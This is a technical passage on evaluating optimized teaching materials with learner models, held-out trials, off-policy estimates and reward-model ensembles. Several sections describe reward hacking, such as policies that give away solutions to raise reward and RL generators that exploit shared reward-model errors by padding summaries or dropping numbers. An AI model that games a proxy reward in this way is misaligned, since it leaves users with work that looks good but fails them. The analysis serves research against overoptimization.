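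The review gives little information about the size of the simulator gap, because a study can find a significant benefit without reporting what its model had predicted. It identifies three studies without a significant benefit in which the researchers had estimated the policy's effect with a single simulated learner, and the simulation had been too optimistic. One of the three was the reviewers' own. The optimizer's curse would produce such overestimates if the same model both selects a policy and estimates its benefit. But three cases can't show how often this happens, because the review doesn't report how many single-model predictions proved correct.

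### A five-week trial of a reading app

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) reports a more recent classroom trial that compared an RL policy with a strong baseline. Primary-school children used a reading app in which a cartoon owl responds to mistakes by commenting on the answer, giving a hint by pointing to a tutorial video, or showing the solution. In the standard version, the owl followed a fixed sequence designed by experts in educational psychology. In the experimental version, an RL policy chose among the three responses. The policy learned first from the records of 144 children who had used the app before, then continued to learn during the trial.

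The researchers randomly assigned 56 German children aged 7 to 10 to the two versions. The children used the app for 45 minutes once or twice a week for five weeks. Before and after, they took a reading test of 60 sentences, each containing one word that didn't belong.

| Version | Children with both scores | Average percentile before | Average percentile after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 27 | 38.2 | 52.8 | 14.6 |
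| Experts' fixed sequence | 26 | 33.5 | 51.2 | 17.7 |

Both groups improved significantly, but their gains did not differ significantly. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 12 percentile points in favor of the experts' version to 6 in favor of RL. The trial therefore makes a large advantage for RL unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

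The trial provides much less evidence about proxy error, because Riedmann and colleagues had no predicted reading gain to compare with its result. They did not train the policy on simulated children because they considered it impossible to simulate how young learners behave. The closest thing to a proxy score was the policy's reward, which depended on whether the child's next answer in the app was correct and on the child's accuracy so far.

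The average total reward per child was 41.5% higher during the trial than in training on the old records, yet the children read no better than those who used the experts' version. This is only weak evidence of a Goodhart effect. The total adds up rewards over all of a child's answers, and children in the trial had about 67 interactions per game, compared with 40 to 60 in the old records, so they could have earned more reward just by answering more often. The null result could also have occurred without any fault in the reward, because the policy had not settled by the end of the trial, controlled only the response to mistakes, and was compared with an app that had already improved children's reading in an earlier study.

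The policy showed the solution more often to children who were struggling. This resembles the math tutors giving away answers, and it could have raised the policy's reward without improving the children's reading. The trial did not test whether showing the solution more often slowed anyone's progress.

### Conditions for good transfer

The learner model has to include the processes that determine the outcome. The most direct evidence comes from early vocabulary experiments in the 2019 review. Two studies optimized practice with a model that left out forgetting, and neither found a benefit. In a third, a policy based on a more sophisticated model beat random order, but one based on a model without forgetting did not, on the same task. Later policies with richer models of memory sometimes outperformed those that used Atkinson's three-state model. These comparisons are more informative than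 comparisons between vocabulary and mathematics because they kept the type of task the same.

Fitting the model to relevant human data also helps, as it did for the chat assistants that Suh and colleagues trained. The data need to cover the situations that optimization will create. Dezfouli and colleagues used networks of no more than ten cells to limit errors from extrapolation. In teaching, a change of students or materials can cause the same errors. Before running a second experiment, the reviewers checked their policy against several models with a method called the robust evaluation matrix. They again found no benefit, and afterward noticed that both the students and the order of the problems differed from those in their data.

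Responding to the person during the session may also help. In the two-square task, the network received each choice the person actually made, so a wrong prediction on one trial did not leave it with a false history on the next. A printed sheet is fixed in advance, so if the model wrongly predicts that a learner will know *Fluss* after three practices, the rest of the sheet is still based on that prediction. No experiment here compared the same generator with and without this correction, so how much it helps is unknown.

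In the review, results were better when students were new to the material and the policy had few options. Beginners start from similar positions, which makes them easier to model, and they have more room to improve. But such conditions tend to occur together, so the successes can't show which one matters most. Vocabulary experiments often combine beginners, separate items, a well-tested theory of memory and a single laboratory session. Classroom studies often have none of these, and their students also learn from teachers and homework between sessions.

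A generator that only decides how often to repeat each German word, and in what order, would meet most of the favorable conditions. One that also writes the hints and example sentences has far more ways to exploit errors in the learner model, and much less established theory constrains that model's predictions. For this second generator, the 76% from the two-square task is a poor guide to how many of the predicted words a learner will remember a week later.

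## Testing optimized artifacts on people the generator has not used

How much of a predicted gain learners actually achieve varies so much that a designer can only measure it for a particular practice sheet by giving the sheet to learners. That test can still mislead if the designer has already used the same people, questions or results to build or choose the sheet.

### What to hold out

A learner model may be unusually accurate for the people whose records were used to fit it, so the trial needs people whose data were not used to fit the model or select the sheet. Children in the same class share a teacher and compare answers, so a school trial should hold out whole classes rather than individual pupils.

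The test questions also need to be ones the generator has not used. If S(x) predicts the answers to six particular questions, a search can find sheets that prepare learners for those six and little else. The German sheet has to teach all 40 words, so the designer can't hold any of them back, but can hold back the sentences the test uses them in.

The outcome measure should also differ from the reward when the reward only stands in for learning. If the generator was rewarded for correct answers during practice, the trial should test learners a week later, without hints.

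Finally, the designer has to choose the sheet before the trial begins, because testing several sheets and reporting the best result makes the trial part of the search.

### From pilot to confirmatory trial

Simulations can help a designer decide what to test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "simulate-then-validate" and contrasts it with treating simulated people as replacements for real ones. It cites a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulated improvement is therefore weak evidence of what a trial will find, though it is still a reason to run one.

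For the practice sheets, the whole procedure could have four steps:

1. **Pilot.** Watch 10 to 15 learners use the sheet and ask what they understood. This can expose wrong hints and confusing instructions, but it involves too few people to estimate how much the sheet teaches.
2. **Screen.** If several sheets remain, randomly assign learners to them and use a delayed test to pick one.
3. **Freeze.** Stop changing the sheet. Write down the main outcome, the analysis, the number of learners, and the learner model's prediction for every sheet in the trial.
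4. **Confirm.** Randomly assign new learners to the optimized sheet or a comparison sheet, with equal study time, and test everyone a week later. Whoever marks the tests should not know which sheet each learner used.

Comparing the optimized sheet with an unoptimized one from the same generator shows what the optimization added. To find out whether the optimized sheet is worth using, the trial needs to compare it with a sheet by an experienced teacher. Many of the studies in the 2019 sequencing review could not answer that second question because they compared their policies with random order. A trial with room for both comparisons should include both. Recording the predictions before the trial lets the designer calculate the simulator gap, which Riedmann and colleagues could not do for their reading app.

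A test right after practice would show how much learners forget during the week. But recalling a word is itself practice, so the designer should give the immediate test to everyone or to a separate group. The weakest learners may not return after a difficult sheet, which would raise the average score and make the sheet look better than it is, so the designer needs to report how many returned in each group.

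### How many people the trial needs

Suppose scores on the delayed test have a standard deviation of 8 words, and the learner model predicts that the optimized sheet will add 4 words, or 0.5 standard deviations. Under the usual conventions (a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. With d = 0.5, that is 63 per group.

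If the real effect is only 0.2, or 1.6 words, the trial has a 20% chance of detecting it, and the designer will probably abandon a useful sheet. A significant result in the sheet's favor would overstate the effect, because with 63 people per group only an observed difference of at least 0.35 is significant. Such results would average about 0.45, so the designer would believe the trial had confirmed the simulated 0.5, although the real effect was less than half as large.

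Detecting an effect size of 0.2 takes about 392 people per group. If a fifth of the learners skip the delayed test, the designer has to recruit 490 per group. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals raises the original 392 to about 1,330, if classes have 25 pupils and the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.1.

The designer should therefore base the sample size on the smallest effect that would justify using the sheet, not on the simulated effect. Hullman and colleagues report that language models overestimated human effect sizes in two large comparisons, one of them the set of 156 experiments.

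Screening many sheets also tends to make the winner look better than it is. Suppose a designer tests 20 equally good sheets on 50 people each. The average score for each sheet has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning sheet will appear better than average by about 0.26 standard deviations, or two words, by chance. If the designer then compares that score with the score of a control group of 50 who used another equally good sheet, there is about a 21% chance that the winner will look significantly better, compared with 2.5% for a single sheet chosen in advance.

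This is the optimizer's curse again, with sampling noise in place of model error. It remains even when the sheets really differ. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner will appear to be 0.32 above average but will be only about 0.11 above. Testing the winner on new people removes the bias, but confirming an advantage of 0.11 would take around 1,300 people per group, so the designer might reasonably pick any of the better sheets without testing further.

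### Using held-out data more than once

Recruiting new people is expensive, so designers are tempted to reuse the same held-out group. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reuse can make held-out results misleading. The researchers generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random features each, labeled every record by coin flip, and put half the records in a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The holdout set had helped to choose the features, so it was no longer an independent check.

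Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the holdout data:

- If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the training answer.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
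- When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the particular people in the holdout set and can keep asking questions. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false discovery.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than a teaching study could collect. Suppose a designer wants 20 answers, with 95% confidence that all 20 are accurate to within 10 percentage points, and a budget of five. The theorem's formula would require a holdout set of more than five million people. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout records and looser settings.

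The same work gives a simpler bound that suits smaller studies. If the designer has received only k yes-or-no answers from a holdout set, the next check is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to give a misleading result as it would be with fresh data. For example, after five such answers, a check that would pass a bad model 0.1% of the time on fresh data would pass one at most 3.2% of the time. It therefore helps to check only whether a model passes, instead of looking at its score each time.

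These methods protect evaluations of learner models better than evaluations of new sheets. A designer can test ten versions of a model against the same 200 people's recorded answers. But those records don't include responses to a sheet written afterward, and the 200 people can't study the same 40 words as beginners again.

### Adding predictions to human results

Once a trial has human results, the learner model can make the estimate more precise. But adding its predictions to the data as if they were real scores can bias the estimate, even when the model is accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Errors cause bias when they vary with whatever the study is comparing, as when the model overrates one of the two sheets in a trial more than the other.

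Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the people with real scores to measure the model's error and then subtract it. Suppose a website has pretest results for 10,000 learners, and the designer gives the sheet to 100 people chosen at random from the same population and tests them a week later. The estimate of the average score is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

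where f is the model's prediction from a learner's pretest, X̃ⱼ is the pretest of one of the N = 10,000 learners without a delayed test, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the pretest and real delayed score of one of the n = 100 who took it. The second term is the average model error, e(x), among the people tested. If the model predicts an average of 31.0 words for the 10,000 and 31.4 for the 100, who actually recalled 24.2, the estimate is 31.0 − (31.4 − 24.2) = 23.8 words. It is slightly below 24.2 because the pretests suggest that the 100 were slightly better learners than the rest.

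The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

If real and predicted scores both have a standard deviation of 8 and their correlation is 0.6, the margin is 1.41 words, compared with 1.57 from the human scores alone. A model that overrates every learner by seven words doesn't widen the margin, because the correction removes a constant error. The model only has to predict which learners will do better than others.

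With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be 1.86 words, so the designer would do better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos explained in *PPI++* (2023) that poor predictions can have this effect. The method in that paper multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, this reduces the margin to 1.26 words, about what 155 people would give without the model. When the predictions are useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the human scores alone.

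So far, the gains from simulated people have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 decisions predicted by a language model to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In two large surveys, the gains were up to 14%. For a simple average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between predicted and real answers. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to correct nonlinear prediction errors and reports improvements over earlier methods on four real datasets.

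A randomized trial can use predictions without a large extra group. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) combines predictions from several models with a standard estimate from the trial's own data, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the standard estimate, however biased the models are. In tests on real experiments, this reduced the number of participants needed by up to 20%, which would lower 392 people per group to about 314.

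The prediction model must not have been trained on the scores it is helping to analyze, or its errors on those people will look too small. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that such reuse made confidence intervals too narrow in an analysis of housing prices. A designer who has only one small set of human results can use the method from Zrnic and Candès (2023), *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, to train the model and correct its errors with the same set. This method gave consistently more precise results than setting part of the data aside for training.

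### Learners and raters

Many designers ask experts to rate an artifact instead of testing learners, as Yang and colleagues did for their chess tutor. Experts can catch factual errors and bad explanations, but they still have to predict what a learner will remember.

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) optimized math worksheets and then asked teachers about them. They had first tried using language models as students, but GPT-4, told to act as a complete novice, solved about 40% of a quiz on systems of equations after reading six sentences of a video transcript. They therefore used a language model as an expert that predicts a student's test score instead.

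The evaluator, GPT-3.5, received a description of an eighth grader with low skills, a worksheet, and six test questions, one at a time. It estimated the probability that the student would answer each question correctly, and the average of these probabilities was the worksheet's predicted score. The generator, GPT-4, received up to eight earlier worksheets with their scores and wrote three new ones per round for 19 rounds. It never received the test questions, but the same six determined every score. The first worksheet scored 20, and the scores rose and then leveled off.

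He-Yueya and colleagues checked the evaluator against two findings from published experiments, and its predictions matched both. In a simulated experiment with 120 students, it predicted that worked examples would help weaker students more than practice problems would, but that the two would work about equally well for stronger students. In another, it predicted that varied problems would help students who studied worked examples but not those who only practiced. GPT-3.5's training data probably included descriptions of the published experiments, although the simulated versions used different material and did not mention the originals. Either way, reproducing the direction of a broad effect is much easier than choosing between two similar worksheets.

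Two worksheets that He-Yueya and colleagues print, with predicted scores of 34 and 87, show how much the evaluator's judgment could differ from a careful reader's. The higher-scoring worksheet has three problems, with hints that give the equations, although setting up equations is one of the two skills the student needs to learn. A student who follows the hints correctly will also get an impossible answer to each problem: 6.75 zebras, 6⅔ VIP seats and 10⅔ tulips. In the lower-scoring worksheet, only one of the four problems has this fault. A student could still learn the method from the faulty problems, but a weak student who got 6.75 zebras might well conclude that the method had failed.

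To test the evaluator's judgments, He-Yueya and colleagues recruited 95 people with teaching backgrounds and showed them pairs of worksheets from a set of ten. The teachers saw two sample test questions and used a slider to indicate which worksheet would help an eighth grader more. Excluding those who failed an attention check left 270 ratings from 56 teachers, an average of six for each of the 45 possible pairs.

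The teachers' preferences correlated significantly with the predicted scores (r = 0.66). But with only ten worksheets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91, so the agreement could be slight or very close. The teachers also sometimes saw no difference between worksheets with predicted scores of 60 to 90, which is a serious limitation because a designer would choose the final worksheet from the high scorers. The differences GPT-3.5 predicted may have been real but missed by the teachers, or they may have been model error. A trial with students could have distinguished these explanations, but no students used the worksheets. He-Yueya and colleagues say that such predictions should not replace studies with students.

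The teachers were in effect a second learner model. Their agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflected only a quirk of GPT-3.5, but it doesn't measure what students actually learn. Engagement ratings don't measure that either. One tutoring program described in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* increased engagement but had no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

That synthesis ranks evidence about learners on five levels and applies those levels to 88 studies of tutoring with language models. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each level for the practice sheets.

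| Level | Evidence | Studies that reach it | For the practice sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or response works | 88 | The hints are correct |
| E2 | The teaching is of good quality | 76 | Teachers prefer the sheet |
| E3 | Behavior or task results improve | 27 | Learners get more right while practicing |
| E4 | Real learners make measured gains | 10 | Learners know more words on a test afterward |
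| E5 | Learning transfers or lasts | 1 | Learners still know more words a week later |

On this scale, the teachers' ratings of the math worksheets are E2 evidence. The predicted test scores don't count as E4, because that level requires real learners. The levels rank studies by the claims they can support, not by how well the researchers carried them out, so a careful E2 study may be more trustworthy than a sloppy E4 one. Many of the 88 studies never set out to measure learning. Of the 34 that reported some result for a learner or task, only ten measured human learning.

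Stronger tests are feasible. The synthesis describes a five-month high-school trial in which an RL program chose the difficulty of practice problems alongside a language-model tutor. Students in the RL group did better on an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed sequence. This result is more encouraging for RL than the reading-app trial, and the exam was not part of the training reward.

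### Checking a policy against old records

Sometimes a designer can estimate how a new policy would work from records of people who learned under an old one. The main technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to learners who happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen:

V = (1/m) Σ wᵢRᵢ

Here m is the number of learners, Rᵢ is learner i's result, and wᵢ is the probability of that learner's sequence of activities under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy made two random choices between two words, so each of the four possible sequences had a probability of ¼. If the new policy always uses one of those sequences, the learners who received it get a weight of 4 and everyone else gets 0. With 1,000 learners, only about 250 results would contribute to the estimate. With ten choices, only about one would, so the estimate would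 be nearly worthless.

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used this technique in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* on Refraction, a game in which players split laser beams into fractions. Their policy chose the order of six sets of levels, each teaching one concept. The game had chosen the order at random for 11,300 players over about six weeks. To reduce noise, the researchers weighted each reward using only the choices made before it. They also divided the records by date and scored each policy on a period it had not trained on, since players during a school holiday might differ from those in an ordinary week.

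This check showed that selecting the learner model by predictive accuracy would not have produced the best policy. As the number of hidden states in one model increased from 5 to 20, it kept getting better at predicting held-out players' behavior, but the estimated value of its policy peaked at 10 states. The larger models captured details of behavior that didn't matter for choosing the next concept.

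Mandel and colleagues tested their best adaptive policy on 2,000 new players, divided equally among four conditions. It scored 32% higher than both random order and the game designers' own order, a difference of 0.38 concepts or roughly one level. The designers' order did no better than random, which is another reason not to rely on expert judgment alone. The best fixed order the researchers had found was not significantly better than random either. The researchers had chosen the adaptive policy partly because it did unusually well on one period of old data, so the score they estimated from that data was probably too high. Testing on new players removed that bias. But the score counted concepts completed after the first, and players could quit at any time and took no separate learning test, so the result is E3 evidence.

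More recently, in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) calculated the best policy according to a learner model, then estimated its value both from that model and from student records, using four datasets. They used the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. A correct answer earned more reward on a harder exercise, and a wrong answer earned nothing. For the estimates from records, they divided by the sum of the weights instead of by m, which makes the estimate slightly biased but less noisy.

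| Dataset | Existing policy, from records | Rasch policy, from records | Rasch policy, from the model | Rasch calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.641 | 0.537 | 0.787 | 0.111 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.882 | 1.083 | 1.170 | 0.032 |
| RoboMission | 1.981 | 2.370 | 2.443 | 0.021 |
| Pix | 2.171 | 2.860 | 2.734 | 0.028 |

In the 2009 data from ASSISTments, an online math platform, the model predicted 0.787 for its own best policy, but the estimate from the records was 0.537, below the 0.641 for the policy already in use. Girard and colleagues attribute the difference to the Rasch model's poor calibration on these data. The model predicted gains from harder exercises, but the students' answers did not support that prediction. On the other three datasets, where calibration was much better, the Rasch policy also scored higher on the records.

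The 0.537 is still an estimate, and no student has used the new policy. The platform had assigned a narrow range of difficulties, so few records resembled what the Rasch policy would choose, and the researchers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities. A doubly robust estimate, which starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct its errors, gave 0.623. By that estimate, the Rasch policy would do only slightly worse than the existing one, but the model had predicted an improvement. The reward was based on immediate success on hard exercises, so none of these figures measures how much students learned.

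A designer can use this check for a generator that chooses the order of existing exercises, if earlier learners received a variety of orders. It doesn't work for a newly written hint, because the old policy had zero probability of showing that hint, so there are no results to reweight.

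## Scoring artifacts with several learner models at once

A designer can score new sheets with more than one learner model during the search, when neither trials nor old records can provide the scores. If a memory model overrates back-to-back repetition and a language model overrates boxes reading "Remember this one!", a sheet that exploits one model's error will usually get an ordinary score from the other. How much this helps depends partly on how the designer combines the scores, but mostly on how many errors the models share.

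### Combining the scores

Suppose k models score the same sheet, and Sᵢ(x) is the score from model i. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn these scores into one:

- **Mean:** (1/k) Σ Sᵢ(x). This rewards a high average, even if one model supplies most of it.
- **Minimum:** minᵢ Sᵢ(x). This rewards raising whichever score is lowest.
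- **Mean minus spread:** (1/k) Σ Sᵢ(x) − λD(x), where D(x) measures how much the scores differ and λ sets the size of the penalty. This rewards sheets that score well and on which the models agree.

Coste and colleagues used the variance of the scores as D(x). *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores. The table applies the rules to three practice sheets, using the standard deviation and λ = 1.

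| Sheet | Memory model | Recurrent network | Language model | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 27 | 26 | 27.0 | 26 | 26.2 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 25 | 31.0 | 25 | 24.5 |
| C | 36 | 27 | 27 | 30.0 | 27 | 25.8 |

Each rule picks a different sheet. The mean picks B because of the memory model's perfect 40, the kind of score a fault in one model would produce. The minimum picks C. The spread penalty picks A, although every model scores C at least as high as A, because the memory model's higher score for C counts as disagreement. Halving the penalty would put C first.

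If at least one model does not overrate a sheet, the minimum prediction is no higher than the real uptake. More searching can still lower real uptake without violating this guarantee. For example, the minimum could rise from 20 to 22 words while real uptake fell from 26 to 23.

The minimum also depends heavily on the most pessimistic model. If one model scores every sheet ten words too low, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score. A designer should therefore correct each model's average error on human data before combining them. Reward models trained on preferences have a worse version of this problem, because their training data only determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. Each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, which would make a minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training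 objective that pulls scores toward zero, to make them comparable across models.

### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose that the earlier best-of-n example had k learner models instead of one, each with error variance v, and that the errors of any two had correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

Var(ē) = [kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v(r + (1 − r)/k)

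Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged. When the designer picks the best of 1,000 sheets by the mean score, the winner's expected real uptake is 3.24 / √(1 + Var(ē)). The table uses v = 1 and, as before, a scale of two words per unit.

| Number of models | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Winner's real uptake | Words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
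| 1 | – | 1.00 | 2.29 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.50 | 25.0 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.56 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 25.9 |

Two models with unrelated errors are better than any number of models whose errors correlate at 0.6. A designer who already has one language model will therefore usually gain more from adding a memory model than from adding four more language models of the same family. The second model doesn't have to be as accurate as the first. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two improves on the first alone as long as the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. At exactly three times, the average is no better than the first model, since (1 + 3)/4 = 1.

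Using several models helps more against a rare fault in one of them. If one of five models wrongly predicts 40 words for an otherwise average sheet, the mean rises by only four words, to 24, and a search of 1,000 sheets will usually find an ordinary good sheet that scores higher. Using the lowest of the five predictions as the score removes the effect of the fault completely. If all five models have the same fault, no rule for combining their scores can remove it.

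The designer can't measure r by checking how well the models' scores agree. In this example, two models' scores have a correlation of (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5 if their errors are unrelated and 0.8 if r is 0.6. Close agreement can mean both models are right or both are wrong in the same way, and the designer needs human results on the same sheets to tell which.

A penalty on the spread of the models' scores also misses the errors they share. The variance among the scores averages v(1 − r), so with r = 0.6 they typically differ by about 0.63 units, while the average of five models is typically wrong by 0.82. If errors vary equally on every sheet, the penalty does slight harm, because differences in disagreement are then due only to chance. The penalty helps when the models disagree more on the sheets they misjudge most.

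### Keeping a model for evaluation

A designer can also leave one model out of the search and use it only to score the finished sheet. The generator never receives this model's score, so the search doesn't optimize for it. But a search that exploits errors in the other models will also exploit any errors this model shares with them.

Suppose the search uses a single model and picks the best of 1,000 sheets, which scores 4.58 but has a real uptake of 2.29. With v = 1, the held-back model gives that sheet an expected score of 4.58 × (1 + r)/2. If the two models' errors are unrelated, this is 2.29, the real uptake. If r is 0.6, it is 3.66. In that case the first model predicts that learners will recall 29.2 words, the held-back model predicts 27.3, and learners actually recall 24.6. The gap between the two predictions is only a share 1 − r of the first model's overestimate, here 40%.

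When the models' errors are strongly correlated, holding one model back from the search barely lowers the winner's real uptake. With r = 0.6, searching with four models instead of five lowers it only from 2.50 to 2.49. The best model to hold back is the one built most differently from the rest, although it would also help the search most. If the designer keeps revising the generator until the held-back model's score looks good, that model becomes part of the search, just as a held-out group of people does when it is reused.

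### Ensembles of reward models

Experiments on combining models have mostly used reward models for chat assistants and summaries. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model serves as the gold standard and much smaller proxies are trained on its labels. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data and differing only in the random numbers used to start training and order the examples.

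In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a single proxy of 44 million parameters. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean verdicts and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy verdicts, the gold score eventually started to fall under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In RL, those two rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for straying from the original model.

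Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during RL. With noisy verdicts, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when RL optimized the mean score, and by about 20% when it optimized the mean with a variance penalty. This fits the idea that the mean lets a generator exploit whichever proxy gives the highest score. Going from three proxies to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

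Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed each model's sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models built from different original models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

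This design let the researchers compare ensembles whose members shared an original model with ensembles whose members did not. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the unoptimized generator this often:

| Scoring method | Preferred to unoptimized |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five from the same original model | 87.3% |
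| Mean of five from different original models | 90.0% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. For summaries, the minimum and the spread penalty did slightly better, but only with smaller reward models. Small models and noisy labels both make individual scores less reliable, which may explain why the cautious rules did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

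Even the more varied ensembles shared errors, and RL exploited them. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were in list form, but roughly half of the generator's answers were lists after it was trained against an ensemble for helpfulness. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length, while those optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which easily avoids getting them wrong.

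The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble can greatly underestimate its uncertainty far from the training data, where its members may all extrapolate in the same way. In the earlier example of repeated words, five straight lines fitted to different samples of the records would all overestimate by almost the same amount at 12 repetitions.

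These experiments also show that a held-back model can score artifacts too highly. The larger reward model that scored the results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues also scored the results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, they found more overoptimization in the RL runs. Neither research team had people judge the optimized text, so it is unknown how large these gains would be by human judgment.

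Later work has mainly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers, which share everything else. In RL this reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models, after one pass through the training data instead of three. A review of such methods in *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles made with LoRA, the lightweight form of fine-tuning described earlier, resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output layers. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one, or route each answer to specialized parts of a larger model, though routing generally makes scoring slower. These methods often save resources by sharing a base model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this also leads to shared errors.

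### The robust evaluation matrix

Researchers on teaching have used several models in a different way, to check a small number of finished policies before trying them on students. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, start from the problem that a simulation flatters a policy when the same student model both produced the policy and plays the student. Their method has four steps:

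1. Fit several plausible student models to existing data.
2. List the candidate policies, including the one already in use.
3. Simulate every policy with every model, and enter the predicted results in a table with policies in rows and models in columns.
4. Look for a policy that beats the existing one in every column, or at least in most of them.

Suppose the designer of the German practice sheets has an existing plan and is considering replacing it with one of the two 60-practice plans compared earlier. The columns are the same two models as before, the one without forgetting and Atkinson's three-state model.

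| Plan | Predicted by the model without forgetting | Predicted by the three-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing: 30 words, twice each | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| 40 words, 20 of them twice | 32.2 | 7.0 |
| 20 words, three times each | 19.5 | 7.8 |

Each alternative scores higher than the existing plan under one model and lower under the other, so neither is a safe choice. Averaging the columns would hide this. The 40-word plan has the highest average only because the model without forgetting predicts much larger differences than the three-state model.

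Doroudi and colleagues applied the method to two experiments whose results with people were already known. One was their own experiment with a fractions tutor, where a single model had predicted an improvement that did not appear. They could have seen from the matrix that the new policy might not work. The other was a concept-learning experiment in which optimized teaching had helped, and the matrix supported the policy. These cases show that the method can give sensible answers, but choosing a method after seeing the results is much easier than predicting them.

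The concept-learning data came from *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016). In one task, people used equations such as A + B = 5 to work out which number from 1 to 6 each letter from A to F stood for. The researchers planned their teaching under three models of the learner. In the simplest, the learner has no memory of earlier examples and holds one guess. When a new example contradicts that guess, the learner switches to another that fits the new example. In the second, the learner also remembers some earlier examples, and in the third, the learner tracks how likely every possible answer is.

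Rafferty and colleagues simulated each policy under all three models and then tested the policies on people. The optimized policies generally taught faster than a random order, but none of them beat the comparison policies on every task. A model that is good enough for teaching one concept may therefore be poor for teaching another, even in a laboratory with similar learners.

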